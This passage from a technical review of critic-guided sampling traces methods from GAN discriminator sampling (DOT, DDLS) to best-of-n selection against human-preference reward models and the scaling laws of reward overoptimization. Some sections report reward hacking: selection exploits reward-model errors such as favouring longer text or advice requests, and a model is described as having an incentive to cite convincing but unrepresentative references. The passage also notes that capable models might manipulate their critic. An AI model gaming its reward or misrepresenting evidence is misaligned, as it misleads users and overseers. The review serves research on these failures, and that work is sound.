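The first term penalizes distance from y, and the second rewards a high score. Tanaka searches for the minimum by gradient descent, starting from y.

This worked for points in a plane. On images, however, changing the pixels produced what looked like meaningless noise, similar to the perturbations in adversarial examples. Tanaka therefore moved the search to the latent input. Starting from z₀, the method minimises

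‖z − z₀‖ − D(G(z))/k

and outputs G(z). Every result is then something the generator can produce, which rules out most patterns of pixel noise.

The constant k controls how far the search goes, because a move is worthwhile only if it raises the score by more than k per unit of distance. If k were the steepest slope anywhere, no move would be worthwhile, and staying at z₀ would always be a solution. Tanaka estimates k as the steepest slope between 100 random pairs of samples, which probably underestimates the steepest local slope, so some moves can still be worthwhile. Smaller values of k gave faster improvement, but Tanaka warns that a very small k amounts to maximising the discriminator's score and easily makes FID worse.

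On CIFAR-10, 20 updates lowered the FID of a spectral-normalisation GAN (SNGAN), which limits the slope of its discriminator, from 20.74 to 15.78. The effect on ImageNet was much smaller. In one of four similar trials, the Inception Score rose from 36.23 to 37.29 and FID fell from 43.63 to 42.40. Tanaka also kept one generator fixed and tried discriminators from five differently trained GANs. All five improved its FID, from 25.78 to between 21.07 and 24.47, so the improvement did not depend on using the discriminator trained with that generator.

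### Discriminator-driven latent sampling

DOT moves each image to a single nearby destination. Che, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Your GAN is Secretly an Energy-based Model*, object that this doesn't reproduce the real distribution even when the discriminator is ideal. In their one-dimensional example, every generated point is at −1 and every real point is at some positive number a. The best scoring function with slope at most 1 is D(x) = x for every such a, so D alone isn't enough to locate the real data.

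Their own method, discriminator-driven latent sampling (DDLS), keeps the gradient but goes back to the target of rejection sampling. Accepting images in proportion to e^(L(x)) yields the distribution

p*(x) = p_g(x) e^(L(x)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a tilted distribution: the base distribution multiplied by an increasing function of the critic's score and then renormalised. With an ideal discriminator, p* equals the distribution of real images. A method that moves towards probable images in small steps would need the gradient of log p*, which contains p_g, and p_g has no formula.

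The latent input does have a known distribution p₀, usually a standard normal, and Che and colleagues use this to avoid p_g. Imagine running rejection sampling and writing down the latent input of each accepted image. The procedure draws z from p₀ and keeps it with probability proportional to e^(L(G(z))), so the accepted latent inputs follow

p_t(z) = p₀(z) e^(L(G(z))) / Z.

The accepted images are G(z) for these inputs, and they follow p*. Any other method of drawing z from p_t therefore also produces images that follow p*. So DDLS and exact rejection sampling have the same target, whether or not the discriminator is accurate.

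Physicists write such a distribution as e^(−E(z))/Z and call E the energy, so that low energy means high probability. Here

E(z) = −log p₀(z) − L(G(z)).

Che and colleagues sample from it with Langevin dynamics, a noisy form of gradient descent:

z_(i+1) = z_i − (ε/2)∇E(z_i) + √ε·n_i,

where ε is a small step size and n_i is fresh standard normal noise. For a standard normal prior, −log p₀(z) is ‖z‖²/2 plus a constant, so the update becomes

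z_(i+1) = z_i − (ε/2)z_i + (ε/2)∇L(G(z_i)) + √ε·n_i.

The term with −z_i pulls the latent input back towards the origin, the gradient of L pushes it towards images with higher logits, and the noise keeps it moving. The walk starts at a random draw from p₀ and ends after a fixed number of steps. The generator then turns the last z into an image.

The walk samples exactly from p_t only in the limit of infinitely small steps and unlimited time. Che and colleagues used a step size of 0.01 and up to 1,000 steps. They mention that a Metropolis–Hastings test after each step would remove the error from finite step size, but they present the algorithm without one.

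Che and colleagues expect DDLS to be more efficient than DRS because it can use the gradient to change a bad image, while DRS can only discard it. Like DRS, DDLS can't supply a category of image that the generator never produces. As a partial remedy, they suggest adding a little random noise to the generator's output and including that noise in the walk, so that slightly unrealistic images can move towards real ones.

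#### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet scores

Che and colleagues first repeated Turner and colleagues' tests on DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, and WGAN, a GAN that trains on an estimate of the Wasserstein distance. The table gives Inception Scores, using the calibrated versions of DRS and the MH-GAN.

| Selection | DCGAN, CIFAR-10 | DCGAN, CelebA | WGAN, CIFAR-10 | WGAN, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.88 | 2.33 | 3.07 | 2.79 |
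| DRS | 3.07 | 2.87 | 3.14 | 2.86 |
| MH-GAN | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.31 | 2.89 |
| DDLS | 3.68 | 3.37 | 3.61 | 3.09 |

DDLS leads in every column, though from a low starting point. Tanaka's small GANs scored 6.5 or more on CIFAR-10 before any selection. The theory also doesn't strictly cover the WGAN columns, because a WGAN's discriminator doesn't estimate a density ratio. Che and colleagues justify using its score as a logit only as an approximation.

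A stronger test used a publicly available SNGAN trained on CIFAR-10. DDLS raised its Inception Score from 8.22 to 9.09 and lowered its FID from 21.7 to 15.42. BigGAN, which also uses category labels, scored 9.22 and 14.73. Calibration contributed little this time, since the uncalibrated discriminator gave 9.05 and 15.76. DOT had reached almost the same FID on a different SNGAN with 20 updates, so the evidence for preferring DDLS to DOT on CIFAR-10 is mainly the Inception Score.

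On ImageNet, the Inception Score of an SNGAN rose from 36.8 to 40.2. Che and colleagues call this experiment preliminary and report no FID. They also contradict themselves, writing in the main text that they fine-tuned the discriminator and in the appendix that they had not yet calibrated it. Every 200 steps, they cut the step size to a tenth and reduced the noise. If they cut the noise by the same factor, it fell faster than the Langevin formula allows, and the later steps were close to plain gradient ascent, although too short to move z far.

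On the 25 Gaussians, 98% of DDLS samples lay within four standard deviations of a cluster's centre, against 90% for DRS. The comparison may be unfair, because Che and colleagues describe clusters with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a variance of 0.01), twice what Azadi and colleagues used. If the 98% refers to those clusters, a DDLS sample could lie twice as far from the centre and still count as good.

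DDLS is also slow. It runs for up to 1,000 steps, each requiring a forward and a backward pass through both networks, while DRS at a 14% acceptance rate needs about seven draws per image. Verine and colleagues consider DOT, DDLS and similar later methods inefficient when sampling time is limited.

### Gradient search and the critic's errors

None of these papers compares how much gradient search and rejection sampling exploit the same critic's errors. The algorithms give some reason to expect a difference, even though DDLS and exact rejection sampling have the same target distribution.

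Suppose one latent input in ten million produces an image with a strange texture, and the discriminator wrongly gives this image a logit of 20, while the estimated density ratios of all other images average 1. In the tilted distribution, the strange image has a weight of 10⁻⁷ × e^20 ≈ 49, against 1 for all other images combined, so a perfect sampler would return it 98% of the time.

DRS would almost never return the strange image. At a 14% acceptance rate, the chance that it appears among the 357,000 draws behind a set of 50,000 images is about 3.5%. The MH-GAN, with 640 draws for each of 50,000 outputs, would draw it about three times and probably keep it each time. In both cases the sampler is far from its target distribution, and the limited number of draws protects it from the critic's worst error. A gradient walk is less protected, because if the logit rises gradually towards the strange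 image, the walk can reach it from latent inputs that are not rare.

The prior and the noise limit this. The target multiplies e^L by the prior probability, so a region with a prior probability of one in ten million outweighs everything else only if its logit is above about 16. With a logit of 10 instead of 20, the strange image would make up only 0.2% of the outputs. The noise maintains these proportions by pushing the walk out of small regions as well as into them.

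Multiplying the noise by √T changes the walk's limiting distribution from e^(−E) to e^(−E/T), which concentrates on the lowest energies as T shrinks. At T = 0 there is no noise and sampling becomes maximisation, so the walk climbs to the nearest peak in probability and stays there, however small the region around the peak is.

Removing the noise also changes the effect of the prior. In 128 dimensions, nearly all draws from a standard normal distribution lie about √128 ≈ 11.3 from the origin, although the density is highest at the origin. In DDLS, the noise balances the prior's pull towards the origin. Without noise, this pull would draw z towards inputs that the generator almost never received in training. Tanaka, whose updates contain no noise, keeps z near the usual distance by removing the part of each update that points towards or away from the origin. When he skipped this correction,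 the images could still look improved, but both the Inception Score and FID got worse.

Tanaka's experiments come closest to testing the argument. On the 25 Gaussians, he compared DOT with plain ascent on the discriminator's score, which has no distance penalty. Plain ascent clustered the points too tightly around the peaks. On a spiral-shaped dataset, it lost many regions that the real data covered.

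He found a similar reversal on CIFAR-10. With small steps, both DOT and plain ascent kept raising the Inception Score, but FID stopped improving after 40 to 50 updates and then began to rise. DOT's distance penalty slowed the rise in FID but did not prevent it. With steps ten times as large, FID fell from 22.37 to 17.61 in the first 10 updates and then climbed to 58.64 by the 90th.

This looks like overoptimization, but Tanaka's plots show the Inception Score and FID, not the discriminator's own score. The largest steps may have overshot, which could have lowered the discriminator's score along with image quality. Overshooting is a less natural explanation for the small-step result, which suggests that the discriminator stops being a reliable guide after a few dozen updates.

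Apart from the combined reduction on ImageNet, Che and colleagues didn't run DDLS with less noise or none, so their results don't show how much the noise protects. They tracked the energy and the Inception Score every ten steps but published FID only for the final images, so those measurements would not have shown FID getting worse late in the run, as it did in Tanaka's.

### Filtering text with a discriminator

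A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Tokens are discrete, so a small gradient step away from one does not produce another. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) therefore rules out Langevin dynamics, which relies on such steps. A critic can still score complete drafts.

In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) tried this as part of a wider study of GANs for text. They mainly criticized earlier researchers for measuring the quality of the text and ignoring its diversity. Quality can be traded for diversity in any language model by adjusting the temperature, a number that divides the model's token scores before they become probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and at a temperature of zero the model generates the same sentence every time.

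Caccia and colleagues showed that measuring quality alone can be misleading. They used artificial data generated by a known "oracle" network and scored each model by the probability the oracle assigned to its samples, with lower scores meaning higher probability. The best published GAN scored 6.91, and an ordinary language model, trained to predict the next token, scored 9.40. Lowering the language model's temperature to 0.4 improved its score to 5.50, and lowering it to 0.001 improved the score to 4.58, but at 0.001 the model produced the same sequence every time. Caccia and colleagues therefore plotted quality against diversity for each model across a range of temperatures. The ordinary language model did at least as well as the GANs at every level of diversity they tested, and it did better on real news text.

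Selection by a critic therefore has to do better than lowering the temperature. In an appendix, Caccia and colleagues froze a generator, trained a discriminator on its samples, and kept only texts that scored above a threshold. They tried one discriminator with the same architecture as the generator and another that was the best of 100 configurations. Raising the threshold should have raised quality and lowered diversity, but the samples covered only a small part of the range that temperature covers. Caccia and colleagues concluded that the method "can't move the models further in quality-diversity space" and advised against using it to obtain high-quality text.

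The result is evidence against threshold filtering with those discriminators, but it doesn't test DRS. On the 25 Gaussians, DRS had kept clusters that a hard threshold lost. The appendix also doesn't report how accurately the discriminators distinguished real text from generated text, and no selection rule could have gained much from them if they were barely better than chance.

Caccia and colleagues did slightly better in the same study with another filter, which rejected texts that had low probability under the generator itself. This gave a somewhat better trade-off than temperature, because lowering the temperature of each token in turn makes the beginnings of sentences too uniform. But the time needed grew exponentially with the threshold, so they could not push the method far towards high quality.

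### Residual energy-based models

Deng and colleagues got better results from a discriminator by using its score as a density ratio. Their model multiplies the probability that a language model gives to a passage x by an exponential correction:

P(x) = P_LM(x) e^(−E(x)) / Z.

The language model stays fixed, and a second network learns the energy E. The method is called "residual" because the second network learns only what the language model gets wrong. Setting L = −E gives the tilted distribution of DRS and DDLS, with a language model in place of the image generator.

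Deng and colleagues train E by noise-contrastive estimation, a technique for fitting models whose normalising constant Z nobody can compute. Here it amounts to training a classifier to tell human text from the language model's continuations of the same opening. They maximise

E_human[log σ(−E(x))] + E_LM[log σ(E(x))],

where the averages are over human and generated passages. This is the discriminator's objective in a GAN whose generator never changes. The ideal −E is therefore the log of the density ratio, as for a GAN's discriminator, and P is then the distribution of human text, provided that the language model can produce every human passage.

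The critic has an advantage over the language model because it scores the finished passage, while the language model generates each token before the later ones exist. Deng and colleagues could therefore build the critic from BERT and RoBERTa, pretrained networks that use the words on both sides of each position.

#### Resampling drafts

Sampling exactly from P is infeasible, so Deng and colleagues sample from it approximately. They generate 40 tokens after a 120-token opening, with a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens, which makes Z a sum over roughly 10^188 possible continuations.

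1. Draw n continuations from the language model.
2. Compute the energy E of each one.
3. Pick one of the n at random, with probability e^(−E) divided by the sum of e^(−E) over all n, and return it.

For three drafts with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the procedure returns them with probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Best-of-3 would always return the draft with a logit of 2. Later researchers studied this procedure, with an adjustable strength, under the name soft best-of-n.

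The procedure needs no bound M and always returns an output after n draws, so the amount of computation is predictable. As n grows, the distribution of its outputs converges to P, so a larger n doesn't push selection beyond the target as it does in best-of-n. With a finite n, no passage can become more than n times as likely as it was under the language model, however much the critic overrates it. In practice, Deng and colleagues also restrict the language model to its k most probable tokens at each position, which improves the drafts but means that the distribution of outputs no longer converges to P.

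#### Perplexity and human judgements

The usual test of a language model is its perplexity on held-out human text, which is roughly the effective number of candidate tokens at each position, so lower is better. A model that assigns very low probability to some human passages scores badly, so perplexity penalises lost coverage and is a better check on selection than the Inception Score.

Computing it requires log Z, which Deng and colleagues estimate from samples. The obvious estimate is the logarithm of the average e^(−E) over n drafts,

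T_n = log((1/n) Σ e^(−E(x_i))).

On average, this estimate of log Z is too low, because the logarithm of an average responds less to unusually large values than to unusually small ones. An estimate that is too low makes the model's probabilities too high and its perplexity look better than it is. Deng and colleagues therefore add a second estimate, (2n − 1)T_n − 2(n − 1)T_(n−1), which is too high on average once n is large enough, so the true value lies between the averages of the two.

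Deng and colleagues tested the model on about half a billion words of fiction and about 16 billion words of news. Because a critic adds parameters that a larger language model might have used just as well, they also trained two language models with as many parameters as the original model and the critic together. On both collections, the residual models had lower perplexity than the language-model baselines. Human judges also significantly preferred the resampled passages. Deng and colleagues believe this was the first time that an energy-based model had beaten strong language models on both perplexity and human evaluation.

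These results are compatible with those of Caccia and colleagues. Deng and colleagues used weighted resampling instead of a threshold, and their critic could draw on large pretrained networks. Because both things changed at once, the comparison can't show which mattered more. The later study's two measurements also concern different things, since perplexity describes the ideal distribution P, while the judges read passages chosen from a limited number of drafts.

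The critic's reliability probably depended on resampling, which gives it only passages that the language model wrote, the kind of machine text it was trained on. Deng and colleagues cite earlier work by Bakhtin and colleagues, who trained discriminators to separate human from machine text. Those discriminators generalised fairly well to the output of weaker language models when the training and test texts came from the same source, but they were not robust to random changes in the text. A search that edited the words to lower the energy would soon produce inputs unlike the critic's training data, much as Tanaka's search over pixels did.

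## Best-of-n against human-preference reward models, 2020 to 2022

Selecting with a critic that separates human text from generated text, like Deng and colleagues', can at best reproduce human writing, including its bad summaries and wrong answers. From 2020, researchers at OpenAI selected text with reward models, which can score a generated text above anything a person has written. But a reward model doesn't define a target distribution, so the method doesn't indicate when to stop selecting.

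### Summaries of Reddit posts

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Annotators compared nearly 65,000 pairs of summaries, and the researchers trained reward models on their choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then shifted the scores so that Reddit users' summaries of their own posts averaged 0.

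A reward model learns the annotators' idea of quality. In an earlier project, annotators had given high ratings to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and kept checking the annotators' choices. On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On summaries from a model without preference training, the larger reward model agreed with an annotator about 70% of the time, and annotators agreed with each other about 71% of the time.

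But the reward models' errors were systematic. Annotators edited some summaries to improve them, and other annotators compared the versions. When an edit made a summary longer, people preferred the new version 89% of the time, and the larger reward model scored it higher equally often. When an edit made a summary shorter, people still preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the main text and the appendix give different figures). The smaller reward model also overrated requests for advice, possibly because two thirds of the training posts were about relationships, and people often ask for advice about those. On posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, adding "What should I do?" to a human-written summary raised the smaller model's score about two times in three and the larger model's about one time in four.

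Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n to test how far they could select on a score before the summaries got worse. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it can compare critics with different scales. They drew up to 2,048 summaries per post from the smaller language model and picked the best according to one of three reward models or to ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Annotators then judged the selected summaries. Human preference for the summaries selected by ROUGE peaked at a smaller n, and at a much lower level, than for those selected by any of the reward models. It also fell much faster after the peak.

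The clearest decline came from reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights so that its responses score higher. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to maximise

r(x, y) − λ log(π_RL(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score for summary y of post x, π_SFT is the base model and π_RL is the model in training. The second term penalises KL divergence from the base model, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Annotators found that light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, human preference fell behind the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two became anti-correlated. This was overoptimization with people as the judges.

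One model in that test had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the base model. For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues use the formula KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n, which the next section derives. It gives 1.2 nats for best-of-8, 3.2 for best-of-64 and 6.6 for best-of-2,048. Reaching 250 nats would take about 10^109 samples per post, so the worst reinforcement learning results are weak evidence about best-of-n at any practical n.

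### Answers from a model that browses the web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) applied best-of-n to longer texts. They trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" in a paragraph or so, with references. They first trained it on about 6,000 human demonstrations. Annotators then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, about 16,000 of which were used to train the reward models.

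The researchers tried n = 4, 16 and 64. For a given amount of computation per answer, some selection helped, but beyond a point it would have been better to use the extra computation to run a larger model. They settled on best-of-4 for the 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion-parameter model and best-of-64 for the 175-billion-parameter model. The table shows how often people preferred the largest model's answers, with ties counting as half.

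| Method | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | the same model without selection | 68% |
| Best-of-64 | answers by the human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best-of-64 | the highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning | the same model without it | 58% |

The model had learned to browse by imitating the demonstrators, so one would not expect imitation alone to win more than half of the comparisons with them. For the comparison with Reddit, the researchers removed the citations so that annotators couldn't use them to identify the model's answers, and hired new annotators with minimal instructions.

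Best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning on the same reward model, and combining the two added little. Nakano and colleagues suggest that best-of-64 may have done better because 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites, and the reward model can score the results afterwards. They also note that reinforcement learning needs careful tuning. Finally, they suggest that training the reward model mainly on answers sampled without selection and answers chosen by best-of-n may have made it more robust to best-of-n than to reinforcement learning.

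Human judgements at every value of n would have cost too much. Nakano and colleagues therefore trained a second reward model on a separate part of the comparisons and used it to check the first one's choices. To avoid drawing n fresh answers for every estimate, they drew a larger set of N answers once, sorted them from lowest to highest by the first model's score, and worked out how often each would win. The answer at position i wins a random group of n if the group contains it and the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. The probability of this is

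C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, for example, the top answer wins in three of the six possible pairs, the next in two and the third in one. Averaging the second model's scores with these weights gives its expected score for best-of-n.

The second reward model predicted human preference well up to n = 64. Nakano and colleagues expect it to overestimate human preference at large enough n, because selection would eventually exploit its errors too. Training it on a separate set of comparisons protects against errors peculiar to the first model, but not against errors that both models make.

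### A gold reward model in place of people

Neither group precisely measured the whole rise and fall of human preference under best-of-n, which would have required a great many judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), also from OpenAI, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the company's InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true reward.

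A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labelled the response it scored higher in each pair as preferred. The researchers collected 100,000 of these comparisons, held out a tenth, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then selected responses by proxy score and measured their gold scores. The gold model always gives the same label, unlike human annotators, who contradict one another, so the proxies' errors came from their limited size and data, not from noisy labels.

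Gao and colleagues describe Goodhart's law as a general problem that arises with "static learned models, such as discriminators and reward models", a class that includes the critics used in DRS and RLHF. These critics are fixed after training, but the outputs a sampler selects with them can become steadily less like those they were trained on.

### The best-of-n law

Gao and colleagues write the distance from the base model as d = √KL, because KL behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n, they found that the average gold reward follows

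R(d) = d(α − βd),

with the gold reward of unselected responses set to 0. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Near d = 0, the gold reward rises at a rate of α per unit of distance. The term βd lowers the gain per unit as selection gets stronger.

The peak lies where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/2β. Substituting this value gives a maximum gold reward of α²/4β. At twice the distance, d = α/β, selection has lost all its gains, and the responses are no better on average than unselected ones. (One of the paper's captions describes α/2β as the maximum gold score, but that expression is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

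With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward peaks at 1 when d = 2, where the KL divergence is 4 nats and n is about 150. The gains disappear at d = 4, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples. If a better proxy halves β, the peak moves to 16 nats and the maximum reward doubles to 2. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, drawing a few times more samples than the optimum loses little reward under this law.

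Gao and colleagues chose the formula by trying several on data with n up to 1,000, about 6 nats, so it needed testing on new results. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the results accurately. They had chosen the formula before seeing these results, but raising n 60-fold increases d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

The formula describes averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge" (gold score 0.48) at n = 10. From n = 100 to n = 1,000, it picked a sentence about tornadoes (−0.34), and at n = 30,000 it picked a description of a pothole (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, a sponge, so its scores are also an imperfect measure of quality.

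### Reward-model size and data

When Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size and kept its data fixed, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. Larger proxies had a lower β and reached higher gold scores. The researchers could therefore predict the best attainable gold score for a proxy of a given size.

More data also gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but α and β followed less regular trends. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, which corresponds to a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Repeating the same data barely helped. Averaged over proxy sizes, the loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass through 8,000 different comparisons. Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with equal loss on held-out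 comparisons would be equally robust to selection, whatever their size and training data, but found only weak evidence for this.

Gao and colleagues found that how much selection exploited the critic depended much more on the critic than on the size of the language model, though they tried only two language models. The one with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

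### Best-of-n and reinforcement learning compared

Reinforcement learning with PPO followed a different formula:

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues used the same α for proxies of every size, while β fell as the proxies grew. They note that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

Reinforcement learning has to move much further from the base model in KL divergence than best-of-n to reach its peak gold score, and much further again before that score falls. The two methods' curves look alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. Under both, the gold score rises at first and then declines, although reinforcement learning begins with a larger gap between the two scores and peaks at a higher gold score.

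The reason is that KL counts every change in the distribution, including changes that affect neither reward. Best-of-n changes a response's probability only according to its proxy reward ranking, so all of its KL comes from favouring responses with higher proxy rewards. Reinforcement learning updates the model many times and can shift the wording or format in ways that don't affect either reward. Its KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n. Stiennon and colleagues had already reported a similar pattern with human judges. At equal average reward, the summaries from the two methods were about equally good, but the PPO model was further from the base model.

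KL therefore measures selection pressure within one method, but a given number of nats doesn't represent the same pressure in best-of-n as in reinforcement learning. For the same reason, a penalty on KL doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues added one to reinforcement learning, it raised the proxy score at a given KL but not the gold score, which it affected much as stopping training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

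### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

To explain why the gold score falls, Gao and colleagues use David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of Goodhart effects as regressional, extremal, causal or adversarial.

#### Regressional

In the regressional case, the proxy score is the true reward X plus independent noise Z. If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the expected true reward of a response with proxy score c is

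E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)).

When the true reward and the noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score adds half a point of true reward on average. When the noise has three times the variance, it adds a quarter of a point. This fraction shrinks as the noise grows but never becomes negative, so stronger selection raises the true reward by less than the proxy score but can't lower it. Gao and colleagues prove that the same formula holds approximately when the noise is bounded within a very small range and only the true reward is normally distributed.

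The gold scores in their experiments did fall, so either the noise breaks these assumptions or something else caused the fall. Rare, large errors are enough to break the assumptions, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose that true reward is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the critic's score equals the true reward, except that one random response in 10,000 gets 10 extra points. The true reward of the selected response averages about 2.5 for best-of-100 and 2.9 for best-of-1,000. It falls to about 1.6 for best-of-10,000, because the candidates then usually include an overrated response, which gets selected.

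#### Extremal

Extremal effects arise when the selected responses are unlike those in the critic's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after extra length stops helping. Gao and colleagues expect extremal effects to be the main reason for the decline and the main source of β. β falls as the proxy gets larger, which they interpret as a gradual gain in robustness.

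Best-of-n can effectively leave the training distribution even though it returns only responses that the base model can write. A winner at n = 60,000 is an extremely rare response. The 90,000 training comparisons contained at most 180,000 responses, of which only about three would rank that high for their prompts. The proxy therefore had almost no examples of the responses it had to score correctly.

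#### Causal

A causal effect occurs when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers may be both better and longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look like regressional ones in their data. Best-of-n sampling should suffer less from causal effects than reinforcement learning does. If longer drafts from the base model tend to be more informative, picking a long one still helps on average, whereas reinforcement learning can teach a model to pad its answers.

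#### Adversarial

In the adversarial case, the language model itself manipulates the critic. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see this because they considered their models too weak to do it. They advise caution in extrapolating from their formulas, because more capable models might manipulate the critic and the formulas could then stop working.

Under this classification, α mainly reflects regressional effects and β extremal ones. The proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d, so the proxy's slope minus α measures how much of the selection is for noise. This is an interpretation of a fitted curve, since the experiments didn't separate the two effects. Proxy scores were also harder to model than gold scores, and a straight line in d didn't fit them well.

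### From gold scores to human judgement

All these experiments used language models from the GPT-3 series. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves on the WebGPT task but didn't test other model families. The gold model and the proxies also share an architecture, and the researchers warn that correlation between reward models may keep the findings from carrying over to real use. If the gold model makes some of the same mistakes as the proxy, its score will stay high where people would already see a decline.

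What annotators choose can also differ from what developers want, and an experiment with a gold model can't measure this gap. Nakano and colleagues describe an example from their own project, in which annotators judged whether an answer's references supported it. This gave the model an incentive to pick references that looked convincing even if they didn't represent the evidence fairly. A reward model that predicted annotators' choices perfectly would still favour such answers.

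Later work found the same kind of curve without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation and two related methods, which train the language model directly on the comparisons. They used the Reddit summaries again, with models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters, and took GPT-4's judgements as the true reward. As the models moved away from their starting point, the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the human-written ones rose and then fell, and for the smallest model the decline began almost at once.

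The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d = √KL, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. This supports using √KL as the measure of distance, but leaves open whether the two methods follow different laws. In 2025 experiments with best-of-n, true reward declined again at large n.

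## The two selection rules in one mathematical form, 2022 to 2024

DRS keeps or discards each image at random, while best-of-n compares a batch of responses and returns the one the critic scores highest. Both rules multiply each output's base probability by a weight that depends only on the critic's score. They set the strength of that weighting differently, which determines how each responds to extra draws and to the critic's errors.

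### Reward minus a KL penalty

The KL-penalised objective of RLHF, averaged over the responses from a distribution π, is

E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The constant β sets the price of each nat. (It has nothing to do with the β in Gao and colleagues' best-of-n law.) To find the best π, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this definition turns the objective into β ln Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique solution. It is a tilted distribution, with weight e^(r/β)/Z.

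When the reward is a discriminator's logit L and β = 1, the weight becomes e^L/Z, which is the target Che and colleagues gave for rejection sampling from a GAN. Exact DRS therefore samples from the distribution that ideal KL-penalised training on the logit would reach, without changing the generator's parameters.

With an accurate discriminator, the target equals the real data only at β = 1, but a reward model has no such special value. Suppose annotators prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, and the reward model has learned this exactly. At β = 1, selection multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by 5.4, and at β = 0.1 by about 4,800. The annotators' choices give no reason to prefer one of these values, so the developer has to pick.

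### Statistical rejection sampling

In 2023, Liu and colleagues applied the DRS acceptance rule with preference reward models. They used it to choose training examples, not final answers. Their base model had 770 million parameters.

1. Draw 64 responses to a prompt and score them with the reward model.
2. Find the highest score, r_max.
3. Go through the responses and accept each one with probability e^((r − r_max)/β).
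4. Remove the accepted responses from the pool, find the new r_max, and repeat until eight have passed.

The reward model then labels the better response in each of several pairs drawn from these eight, and the language model trains on the pairs.

The acceptance probability is the e^(L − L_max) of DRS with the score difference divided by β. A response that scores one point below the maximum is accepted 82% of the time at β = 5, 14% of the time at β = 0.5, and about twice in a billion tries at β = 0.05. Every response is accepted as β grows without limit, while only the highest scorer left in the pool is accepted as β approaches zero. In that second case, eight acceptances give the top eight of 64, which is ordinary top-k selection. Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of how far to trust the reward model, with small values suited to an accurate and robust model.

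On the Reddit summaries, β = 0.5 gave a better trained model than 0, 0.05 or 5, measured by how often the reward model scored the trained model's summaries higher than the reference summaries. The hardest selection, β = 0, failed to maximise even this proxy reward, so the result is not overoptimization in the usual sense. One possible reason is that eight top-scoring responses are too similar to make informative training pairs.

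Human raters compared three language models trained in the same way on different pairs. For the Reddit summaries, they chose the model trained on selected pairs 48% of the time, the one trained on the original human comparisons 21%, and the one trained on unselected samples 10%. For assistant replies, the figures were 31%, 15% and 22%, in the same order. These results support selection over no selection, but they don't show whether soft or hard selection works better.

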